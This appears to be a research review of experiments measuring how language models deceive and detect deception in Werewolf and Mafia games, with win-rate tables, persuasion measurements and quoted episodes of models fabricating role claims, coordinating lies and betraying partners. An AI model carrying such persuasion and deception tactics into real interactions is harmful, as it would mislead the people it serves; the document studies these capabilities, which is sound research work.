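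The formula has three numbers per model, estimated for ten models from 14,000 games played by combinations in which at least two players were copies of the same model. In repeated tests, the formula was fitted to four fifths of the combinations and used to predict the rest. Its squared error was 77% lower than that of a constant prediction.

The next table shows the raw results behind the ranking. Each percentage comes from 500 games, in which five different models took turns playing both of the other roles.

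| Model | Wins as mafioso | Wins as villager | Wins as detective |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 40% | 71% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 37% | 72% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | 54% | 71% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 35% | 84% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 33% | 63% | 63% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 28% | 58% | 74% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 25% | 59% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 58% | 50% |
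| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 56% | 23% |

All of these models are now old. The four best deceivers are too close to rank with confidence. Detecting lies is a separate skill from telling them, since Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 Mini deceived about equally well, but Claude was the worst villager in the table and Grok was the best. Llama got its results as a detective because in 70% of those games it never revealed its role. GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round almost every time.

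The mafiosi's win rate depended more on which models they played against than on which model played the mafioso. The best and worst deceivers differed by 20 percentage points. Mafiosi won an average of 9% of their games when Grok 3 Mini played both opponents and 49% when Mistral 7B did, a difference of 40 points. Speaking order also had an effect. Mafiosi won 41% of the games in which they spoke last, compared with 35% overall.

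The formula gives a mafioso the same deception score, m, whoever is listening. This is compatible with listener tracking, because a mafioso that adapted equally well to every villager would have a high m. A mafioso whose lies suited some villagers and not others would cause errors in the formula's predictions. The raw counts contain hints of this. Against two copies of Grok 3 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 won 19 games out of 100 as the mafioso and Grok 3 Mini won 8. Against two copies of GPT-5 Mini, Grok 3 Mini won 49 and Claude Sonnet 4 won 37. A single score per deceiver cannot produce this reversal if both villagers have a positive v, but with so many pairs to compare, chance could have produced it.

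The lies varied little. Costa and Vicente report that when the detective accused the mafioso, the mafioso almost always accused the detective in return, and the mafioso's success depended on how well it did this. This is a stock tactic, but the mafioso has few others in this game. The prompt also mentions deception as one way to win. When the researchers replaced the prompt with a 12-word one, the models' deception scores correlated at only about 0.5 with the original scores, so the ranking depends considerably on the instructions.

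In one printed game, a player tells the lie that Farid could have told to win Edith's vote. Bob, the detective, speaks first and says that Alice is the mafioso. Alice, played by DeepSeek V3.1, replies that she is the detective and has checked Diana, who is a villager. Diana, also played by DeepSeek V3.1, knows she is a villager, says she trusts Alice, and announces a vote for Bob. Alice used the invented check to clear the one player whose vote she needed. But Diana had not yet spoken, so Alice cannot have based the lie on anything Diana had revealed. With only one undecided listener, a fixed rule to clear that listener would give the same result.

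### How an accusation changes a listener's beliefs

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measure the effect of single messages directly in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*. They had seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, play 200 games under the seven-player rules without strategic advice. Claude Opus 4.6 then marked 1,224 messages in which a player either voiced suspicion of someone or flatly accused them of being a werewolf. Two of the researchers relabelled 150 of these messages and agreed with the model on 144.

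For each message, the researchers reconstructed what one or two surviving village-side players had seen up to that point. They gave this history to the model under test and asked it to rate the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village side) to +3 (strongly werewolf side). Then they showed it the message, along with its earlier answers, and asked how far its view of each player had shifted, again from −3 to +3. They repeated this with 40 configurations of open-weight models, ranging from 1 billion to 120 billion parameters.

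A flat accusation by a villager raised the models' suspicion of the accused by an average of 0.98 points, compared with 0.74 for one by a werewolf. Milder statements of suspicion had about half the effect. A werewolf's flat accusation also lowered the models' suspicion of the werewolf who made it by 0.34 points.

Trust in the speaker mattered more than how strongly the speaker worded the suspicion. When the speaker was a werewolf, the shift rose from 0.30 for a mild suspicion to 0.74 for a flat accusation. It rose more, from 0.14 to 0.96, between werewolves the model distrusted and those it trusted. Once a model trusted the accuser, the accuser's real side made almost no difference, with shifts of 0.94 for villagers and 0.96 for werewolves. Whether the accusation was true also made little difference. False accusations by trusted werewolves produced a shift of 0.97, and true ones, in which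 a werewolf denounced its own partner, produced 0.89.

The experiment did not assign trust at random, so trusted players may also have made more believable accusations. The method may also affect the size of the shifts, because showing a model its earlier answer followed by one new message could bias it toward reporting some change or toward staying close to that answer. A control with messages that accuse nobody would show how much of the shift comes from the question itself.

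### When a generic accusation is enough

Accusing somebody is a good default tactic against most of these models, because an accusation makes the average listener more suspicious of the target and less suspicious of the werewolf. The werewolf would not need to know anything about its listeners to use it. The tactic should work even better for a werewolf that has already gained their trust.

Stronger listeners reacted differently in a preliminary test, in which Yang and colleagues gave the same messages to six closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models were better at telling werewolves from villagers even before they read the message. A werewolf's flat accusation backfired on average, as their suspicion of the target fell slightly, by 0.13, and their suspicion of the werewolf rose by 0.50. The table shows how much a werewolf's accusation or stated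 suspicion changed the listener's view of the target, depending on what the listener already thought of the werewolf.

| Listener | Trusts the werewolf | Neutral | Distrusts the werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | +0.72 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| 30 billion parameters or more | +1.00 | +0.60 | −0.12 |
| The six closed models | +0.81 | +0.05 | −0.62 |

Among small models, accusing is the better move in all three columns, so a werewolf may as well do it. Among the closed models, the best move depends on the listener. Suppose Farid is a werewolf, Edith trusts him, Dev distrusts him, and both listeners respond like the average closed model. If Farid accuses Carla, Edith's suspicion of her rises by 0.81 and Dev's falls by 0.62. Dev's suspicion of Farid also rises by 0.87. The accusation helps Farid if Edith has the deciding vote, but if Dev has it, Farid should probably let somebody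 else accuse Carla. Both of them hear whatever he says, so he needs to know what each thinks of him and whose vote matters.

The open-weight models wrote all the messages, so this test shows how the closed models respond to messages but not how they would lie. It also measures stated beliefs, and a small shift in them may not change a vote. Still, it suggests that evidence of listener tracking is more likely to appear in games between strong models, where careless accusations hurt the accuser.

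Yang and colleagues leave the study of the speaker to future work. Researchers could question the villagers before each of a werewolf's turns, much as MafiaScope does after every statement, to see whether the werewolf accuses more often when the villagers who matter trust it.

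## Tests of whether werewolves track particular villagers

The experiment by Yang and colleagues shows how listeners react to an accusation, but not whether the werewolf considered those listeners when choosing what to say. Some researchers study this second question by comparing models' choices with those of skilled human players, or by changing one player's goals. Others build agents that explicitly estimate what the other players think. These studies give only indirect evidence on whether werewolves track particular villagers, because none of them replays one moment of a game with a single villager's remark changed.

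### Formulaic speech and human strategies

Song, Huang and colleagues (2025) complain in *Beyond Survival* that models playing only against one another produce rigid, templated speech. In their example, a model says it is sad that player 2 died and that the village must quickly find the seer and the witch. Any player could say this after any death. Stilted wording does not prove that a lie is a stock tactic, however. If Farid is a werewolf and says "I'm a villager, look at Carla", he is using a formula, but he may still have a good reason for picking Carla.

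In the other, more telling example, from the Foaster arena, a witch had saved a villager from the werewolves. A werewolf then claimed to have been the one attacked. The witch knew whom it had saved but carelessly believed the claim anyway. A werewolf that kept track of what other players secretly knew would have avoided a claim that a living player could disprove.

To score individual choices instead of wins, Song and colleagues collected more than 100 hours of *Panda Kill*, a televised Werewolf programme, with 48 players and 15 variants of the rules. Annotators marked decisive moments involving the best player on the winning side. For each moment, a model reads the public record and answers a nine-option question. The correct option paraphrases what the human player did.

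In the printed example, Player 7 is a werewolf who claims to be the guard. A werewolf in this variant can end the day by revealing itself and leaving the game. Player 7 tells the others that if he and Player 4 were both werewolves, Player 4 could end the day this way, and the werewolves could then kill Player 11 and win. Since this hasn't happened, he argues, he must be the guard. A person devised this lie to sound like a defence to the villagers while telling Player 4, who really is his partner, what to do. The correct option describes that plan.

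Some of the wrong options can help test whether a model tracks its listeners. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them by slightly altering the situation, for instance by changing one or two players' roles or leaving out a public clue, and then finding the best move in the altered version. A model that ignores such details should often choose these options. A researcher could also ask each question twice, once in the original situation and once in the altered one, where one of the wrong options becomes correct. A model that tracks its listeners should switch its answer. Song and colleagues did not make this comparison, and their main scores combine all wrong answers.

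The table gives the share of correct answers for seven of the 15 models they tested. The average covers five kinds of question.

| Model | Deception | Inferring roles | Persuasive statements | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 62% | 88% | 72% |
| GLM-4.5 | 58% | 51% | 70% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 52% | 75% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54% | 52% | 78% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 52% | 80% | 60% |
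| GPT-5 mini | 43% | 42% | 60% | 49% |
| GPT-5 nano | 23% | 28% | 35% | 32% |

A random guess would be right 11% of the time, so even GPT-5 nano did better than chance, although Song and colleagues call its results close to random. Only six of the 15 models scored above 50% on deception, which Song and colleagues single out as a weakness, but 12 did even worse at inferring roles. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have had an advantage because it also wrote the questions and the wrong options. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score much higher.

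The deception score measures lying less directly than its name suggests. It combines questions about spotting other players' lies with questions about keeping up a disguise, so a model could match GPT-5's 53% by being good at one and poor at the other. The prompts also leave out hidden roles, so a model answering for a werewolf has to infer its side from the wording, such as the phrase "the pack's narrative" in the printed example. A model that recognises a well-aimed lie among nine options may also never think of it during a game.

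Song and colleagues also replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries. This lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 on the speech questions by about 5% of their original value, while their votes and role guesses improved by about 7%. The wording of a speech seems to give a model some information that helps it choose what to say, but also to mislead it when it votes. For GPT-5, both changes were under 2%.

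### A player who wants to be voted out

In an ordinary game, everyone except a werewolf's partner can safely vote against whoever looks most suspicious. Mittal (2026) argues in *Triadic Werewolf* that a model can therefore play well by reacting to suspicious behaviour, without considering what any player wants. To separate these two ways of playing, Mittal adds a Jester, who wins only if the others vote it out, in which case both the village and the werewolves lose.

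The game has six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and the Jester. There is no seer, because a seer's checks would give the village reliable information. Players vote once in public, the suspects defend themselves, and a second vote decides. The prompts for the werewolves, villagers and doctor include a warning that a suspicious player may be the Jester. One model plays all ten roles, and the game runs on software adapted from the *WOLF* benchmark.

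Joining an accusation against the main suspect is a familiar way for a werewolf to blend in, but it can backfire here because the suspect may be the Jester. Farid knows who his partner is, so any other suspect is either the Jester or one of seven innocent players. Suppose the Jester is ten times as likely as any given innocent player to become the main suspect. If the main suspect isn't a werewolf, the probability that it is the Jester is 10 / (10 + 7), or about 59%, so Farid should usually avoid accusing that player.

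Mittal ran ten games under each of six conditions. In three of the conditions, the model playing the Jester wrote down lessons after each game and read them before the next. The last column gives the share of games in which at least one werewolf voted for the Jester in the first vote of the first day.

| Model | Jester keeps lessons | Village votes out Jester | Werewolves win | Village wins | Werewolf votes for Jester |
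|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 70% | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 60% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | No | 30% | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Yes | 70% | 0% | 30% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 40% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 60% | 20% | 20% | 30% |

With ten games per row, each percentage can have a standard error of up to 16 points. Mittal therefore ran GPT-4.1 again for about 30 games per condition and reassigned the roles each time, in case the werewolves had been reacting to a particular name. When the Jester kept lessons, at least one werewolf voted for it on the first day in 93% of those games.

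These votes are some of the best evidence for stock tactics in any Werewolf experiment. The werewolves join the accusation even though their prompts include a warning about the danger and they know who their partner is. A more charitable explanation is that a werewolf may expect the Jester to be voted out anyway and prefer not to stand out, though it would then be protecting its cover in a game it was about to lose.

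Mittal also considers whether the werewolves could have recognised the Jester. DeepSeek V3.1 read the public transcripts, guessed every player's role, and identified the Jester 25.1% of the time, against 25% by chance. Mittal concludes that nothing in the transcripts distinguishes a Jester from a werewolf. That may be too strong, since DeepSeek V3.1 is one of the models that failed in the games. A werewolf also has an easier task, because it only has to tell the Jester from the innocent players. On a scale from 0 to 1, the players' average suspicion was 0.65 to 0.81 for the Jester and 0.22 to 0.51 for villagers and the doctor.

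Killing the Jester at night is harder to interpret. Mittal counts this as self-sabotage too, and by that measure GPT-4.1's werewolves sabotaged themselves in 19 of their 20 games, 13 by the vote and six by the night kill. A night kill wastes a chance to remove a villager, but it also removes a player who wins more than half of all games, so a werewolf that understood the Jester's aim might choose it.

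The werewolves' low win rate, by contrast, is not evidence about the Jester, because GPT-4.1's werewolves lost all 11 games in which Mittal replaced the Jester with another villager. They failed to hide in those games even though there was no seer to expose them.

A werewolf that spares the main suspect might be reasoning about that player's aim, or it might be obeying the warning in its prompt. An experimenter could show it the same discussion under rules with and without a Jester. If it joined the accusation only when there was no Jester, it would be taking account of what the suspect might want. Even then, it could know what one player wants without knowing whom Edith suspects.

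The Jester has to make the villagers think it is a werewolf without letting anyone realise that it wants to be caught. Mittal sorted the 141 lessons that the models wrote by whether they contrasted two impressions, such as looking like a werewolf while avoiding looking like a villager. About 15% of DeepSeek's lessons did so, compared with 5% of GPT-4.1's and none of Llama's. DeepSeek's Jester also gained the most from its lessons, which Mittal takes as a sign that this kind of reasoning helps. In the larger run with shuffled roles, however, GPT-4.1's Jester went from winning 63% of games to winning 93%, so simpler lessons may work nearly as well. Most of the printed examples concern how the Jester appears to the group as a whole.

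Mittal also argues that each model lies in the same style whatever its role, which would be odd if it were reasoning about its opponents. The speakers' own labels only partly support this, since GPT-4.1 mostly labelled its statements as distortion when it was the Jester and as strategic deception when it was a werewolf. Even a constant style would not rule out tracking particular villagers, because Farid could fabricate a check in every game and still choose carefully whom to clear.

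### Rating roles and choosing a strategy

Another way to study tracking is to give an agent an explicit estimate of the other players and see whether it lies better. Nakamori and colleagues' agent estimates the other players' hidden roles and switches between supporting allies and attacking opponents. It takes the other players' suspicions into account only through the written criteria for switching.

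The chosen strategy goes into the prompt and changes what the agent says. Under the attack strategy, for instance, a werewolf disputes another player's claim to be the seer by pointing to a lack of evidence. To measure whether such attacks exposed the werewolf, Nakamori and colleagues calculated what share of the other players' ratings went to its true role and how much that share had changed since the previous rating.

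| Games won by | Switching agent, after support | Switching agent, after attack | Always supports | Always attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Village | +0.056 | +0.012 | +0.052 | +0.069 |
| Werewolves | +0.005 | −0.016 | +0.004 | +0.007 |

The switching agent's attacks exposed it less than attacks exposed an agent that always attacked, while support had much the same effect in both designs. Nakamori and colleagues conclude that choosing when to attack lets a werewolf steer the game without arousing suspicion. Timing alone may explain the result, without any skill in the attack itself. Under the criteria, the agent should attack when the others already suspect an opponent or already trust the werewolf, and at such times its exposure might rise slowly whatever it said. Testing this would require making the agent use support at some of those moments.

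Role ratings alone raised the werewolves' win rate from 40% to 57%, and switching alone raised it to 52%. With 30 games per version, the difference between any two of these rates has a standard error of about 13 points. The ratings probably help, but the experiment is too small to show which part matters more.

### An agent that predicts each player's suspicions

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *MultiMind*, built an agent that comes much closer to tracking particular listeners. They point out that most Werewolf agents infer other players' roles but neglect what those players believe, including about the agent itself. Their agent estimates, for example, how much Edith suspects Farid and how much she suspects Dev. It plays the same five-player One Night game as Jin and colleagues' tactic-choosing policy, with one werewolf and four on the village side.

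A language model reduces every statement to codes that record who is speaking, about whom, and whether the speaker supports that player, suspects them, or says they hold one of the five roles. The codes therefore keep Edith's suspicion of Farid separate from her suspicion of Dev, whereas sorting her remarks into a few broad clusters might not. A small network takes the codes as input and estimates B(j, i), the probability that player j would name player i as a werewolf. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 5,000 games between language models, in which they asked every player, after each speech, whom it suspected.

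Before speaking, the agent searches through combinations of up to three coded statements. For each combination, the network predicts everyone's suspicions afterwards, and the agent (player i) picks the plan with the lowest total

Σ B(j, i), summed over every other player j.

A language model then turns the plan into a speech. The agent also reads and chooses labels for facial expression and tone of voice. When Zhang and colleagues removed these labels, it still won more than 60% of its games against every opponent.

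The agent estimates each listener's suspicion separately, but the total gives every listener equal weight. Suppose one statement would leave Edith's suspicion of Farid at 0.1 and Dev's at 0.5, and another would leave both at 0.3. The totals are equal, so the agent has no preference, but Farid should choose the first statement if Edith has the deciding vote. Swapping the two listeners' predicted suspicions would never change the agent's decision.

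The planner also works from the public statements alone. It would suggest the same plan to a werewolf as to a villager in the same seat, and the statement becomes a lie only because a werewolf says it. This should help werewolves blend in, but it also prevents the planner from using what a werewolf knows from the night, such as which villager holds information that contradicts the story. The language model that writes the speech has more information about the game, but its job is to express the planner's plan.

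Zhang and colleagues mixed five kinds of agent at random in 400 games. Their agent won 71% of its games as the werewolf and received 1.05 votes per game. The runner-up, an agent whose language model chose its own discussion tactic, won 67% and received 1.20 votes. The 4-point lead could be due to chance, since its standard error is about 7 points.

Eight volunteers also played ten games each against four randomly chosen agents. They voted for Zhang and colleagues' agent least often, 0.19 times per game, compared with 0.22 for the next best and 0.32 for the simplest agent. If every agent appeared equally often, the gap between the first two is about two votes in total.

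To test the parts of the design, Zhang and colleagues ran 50 games on each side against an agent that simply reasons and acts.

| Source of the suspicion estimates | How the agent searches | Wins as werewolf | Wins as village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Tree search, 1,000 steps | 84% | 50% |
| Trained network | Tree search, 500 steps | 84% | 48% |
| Trained network | Tree search, 200 steps | 76% | 26% |
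| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Tree search, 200 steps | 78% | 28% |
| Trained network | 500 random plans | 76% | 38% |

Every version in the table uses suspicion estimates. Even the one that tries plans at random then picks the plan with the lowest predicted suspicion. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when the agent stops tracking its listeners. There is indirect evidence that the estimates are informative, because raising the number of search steps from 200 to 500 increased the overall win rate from 51% to 66%, and searching harder for low predicted suspicion should not help if the predictions are meaningless. But most of that gain came on the village side. The werewolf's win rate rose by 8 points, about one standard error.

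### Agents with explicit beliefs about roles

*Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which a single DeepSeek model played 1,080 games. Each game has nine players: three werewolves, three villagers, a seer, a witch and a hunter. For each agent, a separate program records how likely every other player is to hold each role, and adds a summary, such as the top suspects, to the agent's prompt.

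The program updates these beliefs after public claims, votes, deaths and private observations. For observer i, player j and role r, the change in log-odds is

w × d × c,

where w is the weight of that type of event, d is whether it counts for or against the role, and c is how credible observer i finds the source. Suppose Edith gives Farid a 25% chance of being a werewolf, and Carla accuses him. With w = d = 1 and c = 0.8, the probability rises to 43%. If Edith finds Carla much less credible and c is 0.2, it rises only to 29%. Gao and colleagues set these factors by hand, and they describe the method as a traceable rule of thumb rather than exact inference.

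| Players who receive beliefs | Games | Village wins | Werewolves win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 200 | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Village side only | 150 | 25.3% | 74.7% |
| Werewolves only | 150 | 31.3% | 68.7% |
| Everyone | 200 | 39.0% | 61.0% |

Removing the beliefs clearly makes the village win less often. The games with beliefs for everyone and the games with beliefs for nobody used the same 200 random seeds. The village won only with beliefs on 58 seeds and only without them on 21, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

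Surprisingly, the werewolves won about 11 points less often when only they received beliefs than when nobody did, with a standard error of about 5. Gao and colleagues stress that this conflicts with the idea that beliefs help whoever holds them, and they leave the cause open. The werewolves may have gained nothing from a list of likely werewolves, since they already know who the werewolves are, and the extra text may have distracted them. Gao and colleagues suggest that a werewolf would benefit more from estimates of who is the seer, the witch or the hunter.

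It is also unclear whether the content of the beliefs mattered. The agents without beliefs were given a prompt designed to include them, but with the beliefs removed, which may have handicapped those agents. Gao and colleagues say future work needs a baseline prompt that never mentions beliefs, and a version with shuffled beliefs. If shuffled beliefs helped the village as much as real ones, the agents would be responding to the presence of a beliefs section, not its contents.

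Gao and colleagues examined wins, votes and special actions such as the witch's poison, but not how the werewolves' false claims changed. They also note that their program is not a full theory of mind, because it doesn't track what one player believes about another's beliefs.

### From added modules to ordinary models

A higher win rate with a belief module shows that the information is useful, but not that a language model without the module works out the same information before it lies. If anything, the improvement suggests that the plain model failed to work it out or to use it. In the experiment by Nakamori and colleagues, the werewolves did better when told to rate the other players' roles, although the model had the same conversation to read with or without that instruction.

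In MultiMind, the agent won about as often with the same number of search steps when Gemini 2.0 Flash replaced the trained network and estimated each player's suspicions directly. So a general language model can apparently make usable estimates of what particular listeners think. But the agent had to query the model separately for each player, repeatedly throughout the search, and planning a single speech took over ten minutes instead of about four seconds. An ordinary agent deliberates far less before writing its lie, so it may have this ability without using it.

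### Private reasoning as evidence

Many harnesses record what a model writes before it speaks. These records don't prove that a werewolf chose a lie to suit a particular villager, though they look like the most direct evidence of it. Suppose a werewolf, Farid, privately writes, "Edith suspects me, so I'll say I checked her and she's innocent." He gives Edith's suspicion as his reason for the lie, but the model might have told the same lie without writing that sentence.

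The printed examples often fall short even of this. Nakamori and colleagues quote a werewolf using the attack strategy. They present the line as part of the debate, but it reads like a private plan. The werewolf's aim is to cast doubt on another player's claim about Jacob to "create disarray among Villagers". It targets a particular claim, but its intended audience is the village in general.

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, agents often did not act on their beliefs. When everyone had beliefs, the agents' actions matched the top recommendation only 21% of the time. This is partly sensible play, because a werewolf's top suspect is usually its own partner, and the match fell to 9% when only the werewolves had beliefs. But it was only 37% when only the village side had them. In a separate comparison, a stronger instruction to follow the beliefs raised the match from 25% to 28% and did not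 improve the village's results.

Gao and colleagues caution against treating every mismatch as a mistake. An agent may have noticed something in the conversation that the program missed, and a werewolf may vote against its partner to look innocent. Beliefs can also influence an action without determining it, such as by making a player more careful or narrowing the list of suspects. The same applies to private reasoning, where a remark about Edith could affect the tone of Farid's lie without affecting its type or target.

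An experimenter can test the influence of the reasoning by editing it. Let r be Farid's reasoning as written, and r′ a version in which Dev, not Edith, suspects him. The model continues from each version to a public statement. If P(L | h, r) ≈ P(L | h, r′) for every type of lie L, counting the target as part of the type, the remark about Edith made little difference. If Farid clears Dev after r′, the reasoning influences the lie. If he does not switch to Dev, the result is harder to interpret, because Edith's real remark is still in the conversation and the model may have relied on it. Changing her remark as well would resolve that ambiguity.

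Mittal's Jester offers a crude version of this test. Before playing, the model read lessons it had written earlier, and in the run with shuffled roles, the Jester did much better in the games with lessons. Text of this kind can therefore affect how a model deceives. But the run compared a whole list of lessons with none, so it doesn't show whether the lessons about two audiences caused the improvement.

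The problem largely disappears in MultiMind, which is designed so that the predicted suspicions determine the plan. An experimenter can change one estimate and see whether the planned statement changes. An ordinary model's private reasoning can also mislead by omission. The model might respond to Edith's suspicion without writing it down, so a failure to mention her is weak evidence that it ignored her.

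### Reasoning for the village and reasoning for a lie

Much of the evidence that models reason about other players comes from the village side, which has to find the werewolves. Being good at this doesn't necessarily make a model good at lying. Costa and Vicente found that detecting lies and telling them were separate skills in Mini-Mafia.

Nakamori and colleagues found that role ratings alone helped the werewolves but lowered the villagers' win rate from 60% to 45%. They suspect that the villagers' ratings were too inaccurate to be useful. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the clearest change in behaviour was on the village side, where the witch poisoned the wrong player in 22 of 29 attempts without beliefs and in 4 of 11 with them. This improvement has no obvious counterpart for a werewolf choosing a lie. Song and colleagues found that models playing the witch did best at voting and inferring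 roles, while models playing the werewolf or the seer did best on the speech questions.

An estimate of what other players suspect may carry over between the werewolf and village sides better than an estimate of their roles. Zhang and colleagues' agent uses the same calculation on both sides, since an innocent player also benefits from looking innocent. In the mixed games, it had the highest win rate on both sides. Its lead was larger on the village side, where it won 44% of games and the next best agent won 37%.

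## Lies kept up over several days and shared between teammates

If Farid, a werewolf, claims to be the seer on the first morning, he has to report a new check every day the game continues, whereas a lie told just before the deciding vote has to work only once. Each report must agree with his earlier reports, his votes and the deaths in the night. His partner Ben also has to tell a compatible story.

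### How a partner can expose a false seer

Suppose Farid says on the first morning of the invented game that he is the seer and has cleared Edith, and then everybody abstains from the vote. Because of his claim, neither werewolf can easily accuse Edith. If Farid had called Dev a werewolf instead, the werewolves could not safely kill Dev, whose death would disprove the accusation. The longer Farid lives, the more the villagers should wonder why the werewolves have spared a player who claims to be the seer.

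That night the werewolves kill Dev. In the morning Ben speaks first and says, "Farid has cleared Edith and me, so it has to be Ana or Carla." This would have been harmless after Farid reported his second check, but he has not reported it yet, and Edith asks how Ben knows the result. If Farid now says that he checked Ben, the two seem to have arranged it. If he names somebody else, Ben has made up a result for him.

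To avoid this mistake, Ben has to distinguish what Farid has said in public from what he expects Farid to say, but he doesn't need to know whom Edith suspects. A werewolf can keep a story consistent by checking it against the log, so a lie that lasts for days may still be a stock tactic carried out carefully.

### Six players and a mayor

In 2025 the French start-up Foaster published a benchmark in which werewolves have more to keep consistent than in most arenas. Each game has two werewolves, a seer, a witch with one antidote and one poison, and two ordinary villagers. Before the first night the players elect a mayor, who breaks tied votes and may well be a werewolf, and the election leaves a record of who supported whom. The werewolves plan in a private chat at night, and each day has three rounds of discussion.

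One model plays both werewolves and another plays the whole village. Each pair of models played ten games, presumably five with each model as the werewolves, so each of the seven models played 30 games in that role. (The Decoder writes that each pair played ten games per role, but that would make 420 games, not the reported 210.) The last two columns of the table show how often the village voted out one of its own members when each model played the werewolves.

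| Model | Elo | Elo as werewolves | Elo as village | Innocent voted out, day 1 | Innocent voted out, day 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1492 | 1508 | 1476 | 93% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1261 | 1163 | 1360 | 60% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1188 | 1103 | 1273 | 50% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1176 | 1077 | 1274 | 40% | 32% |
| GPT-5-mini | 1173 | 1107 | 1239 | 41% | 33% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1130 | 1168 | 1091 | 53% | 30% |
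| GPT-OSS-120B | 980 | 931 | 1030 | 14% | 0% |

GPT-5 clearly ranked first, winning 58 of its 60 games (96.7%). Most of the other gaps are too small to interpret with so few games. Kimi-K2 had the second-highest rating as a werewolf but came sixth overall because it played poorly as a villager. Newer models have since replaced all seven that were tested.

### What the second-day figures measure

Foaster calls the last two columns "manipulation success", which overstates what they measure, because villagers can vote out an innocent player without any help from a werewolf. If somebody dies on the first night, three of the five survivors are innocent, so choosing a player at random would eliminate an innocent one 60% of the time. If the witch prevents the death, the figure is 67%. On the first day, Gemini 2.5 Pro's werewolves did about as well as they would have if the village had chosen at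 random, the five models below them did worse, and only GPT-5 did clearly better.

Most models' figures are lower on the second day than on the first. The Decoder reports Foaster's explanation that deception gets harder because players have more information by then. That is plausible, but the two columns also cover different games. If somebody dies on the first night and the village then votes out an innocent player, two werewolves face two villagers, and the next kill wins the game unless the witch intervenes. Many games with the most successful first-day deceptions therefore end before a second day, while games in which the village caught a werewolf usually continue. This difference could lower a model's figure even if its lies held up equally well on both days.

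GPT-5's steady 93% is still impressive, since a random vote on the second day would hit an innocent player between 50% and 75% of the time in the most common situations. GPT-5 did have one advantage. No model played against itself, so its werewolves never faced the best village in the pool, which was GPT-5's own. Every other model played five of its 30 games against that village. But even if all five went badly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaving them out would only raise its first-day figure from 60% to 72%.

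The only evidence of what the werewolves said is in the episodes that Foaster chose to print, since none of these figures shows it. Foaster describes some of these episodes as typical but gives no counts.

### Knowing too much

Several models gave themselves away by mentioning something that only a werewolf or the witch could know. In one game nobody died on the first night, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a werewolf called Bob, said that the witch's rescue of Diana made her look innocent. The players had been told that nobody died, but not whom the werewolves had attacked. The villagers, played by GPT-5, noticed at once and voted Bob out.

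Kimi-K2, playing the werewolf Hugo, made the same slip and tried to cover it with a lie. Hugo asked why the werewolves had chosen Alice, and Alice asked how he knew. He answered that he was the witch and had saved her. That explained how he knew, which a simple denial could not have done. In the model's private reasoning, Hugo expects the real witch, who would know the claim was false, to stay silent to protect herself. If she speaks, he plans to accuse her of trying to get rid of him.

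Hugo, a werewolf, considers what the witch knows and wants, although he doesn't know which player she is. He overlooks what she can do without speaking, and she poisons him. Another account appears to describe the same game from the witch's side, with Qwen3 playing her. She says nothing while the village votes out Hugo's partner, then poisons Hugo that night.

### Two werewolves with one script

Both werewolves are copies of one model in the same situation, so they tend to make the same arguments. This helps them agree on a plan but makes it hard for them to look independent. In one game, two werewolves played by GPT-OSS-120B were under suspicion, and both replied in nearly the same words that the witch's rescue of the mayor was oddly timed. A villager remarked that they had "read the same script", and the village eliminated both.

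Foaster recorded the effect of such a shared story in one game by asking the villagers, after every message, how willing they were to vote out Nina, a werewolf. Nina and her partner Mona, both played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, had been the only two to vote for her as mayor. When the others asked about this, both dismissed it as a difference of opinion about leadership. After they said this, Hugo's willingness to eliminate Nina fell from 75% to 73%, and Liam's from 75% to 70%.

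Then Bob pointed out that the two answers were almost identical and announced that he would vote for Nina. His figure rose from 65% to 85%, Hugo's from 73% to 85% and Liam's from 70% to 80%. The shared story had worked a little until Bob compared the two answers. His announcement may have influenced the others as much as his reason did, and this is only one game.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's werewolves divided the work better in another game. Liam, a werewolf, suggested that the player the witch had saved should come forward, and three villagers accused him of fishing for information. His partner Grace attacked the accusers instead of defending the suggestion. She criticized them for making the same point in almost the same words, called them "a suspicious bloc", and proposed voting out one of them, Mona. The mayor, an innocent player, led the vote against Mona, who was the seer.

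I would call Grace's lie a stock tactic with well-chosen evidence. She used a common sign of werewolves to accuse villagers, based on what three players had just said. But the same accusation would fit any three villagers who agreed with one another, and nothing in the printed excerpt shows that Grace had worked out Mona's role.

Teammates can also coordinate by simply backing up each other's lies. Grok-4, which Foaster added later, played a werewolf whom the real seer had correctly named. The werewolf made the standard counter-claim that he was the seer and his accuser was a werewolf. His partner immediately said that he trusted this false check, and the remaining villager voted with them.

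### Giving up a partner

Werewolves also vote against their own partners to look trustworthy, which players call "bussing". It helps more in games like these, which reveal the role of anyone who is voted out. In one game, Kimi-K2 played the werewolves Grace and Mona, who voted against each other after the village had turned on Mona. Grace reasoned in private that Mona could not be saved and that the vote would distance her from Mona. Mona hoped her vote would confuse the others about who her partner was.

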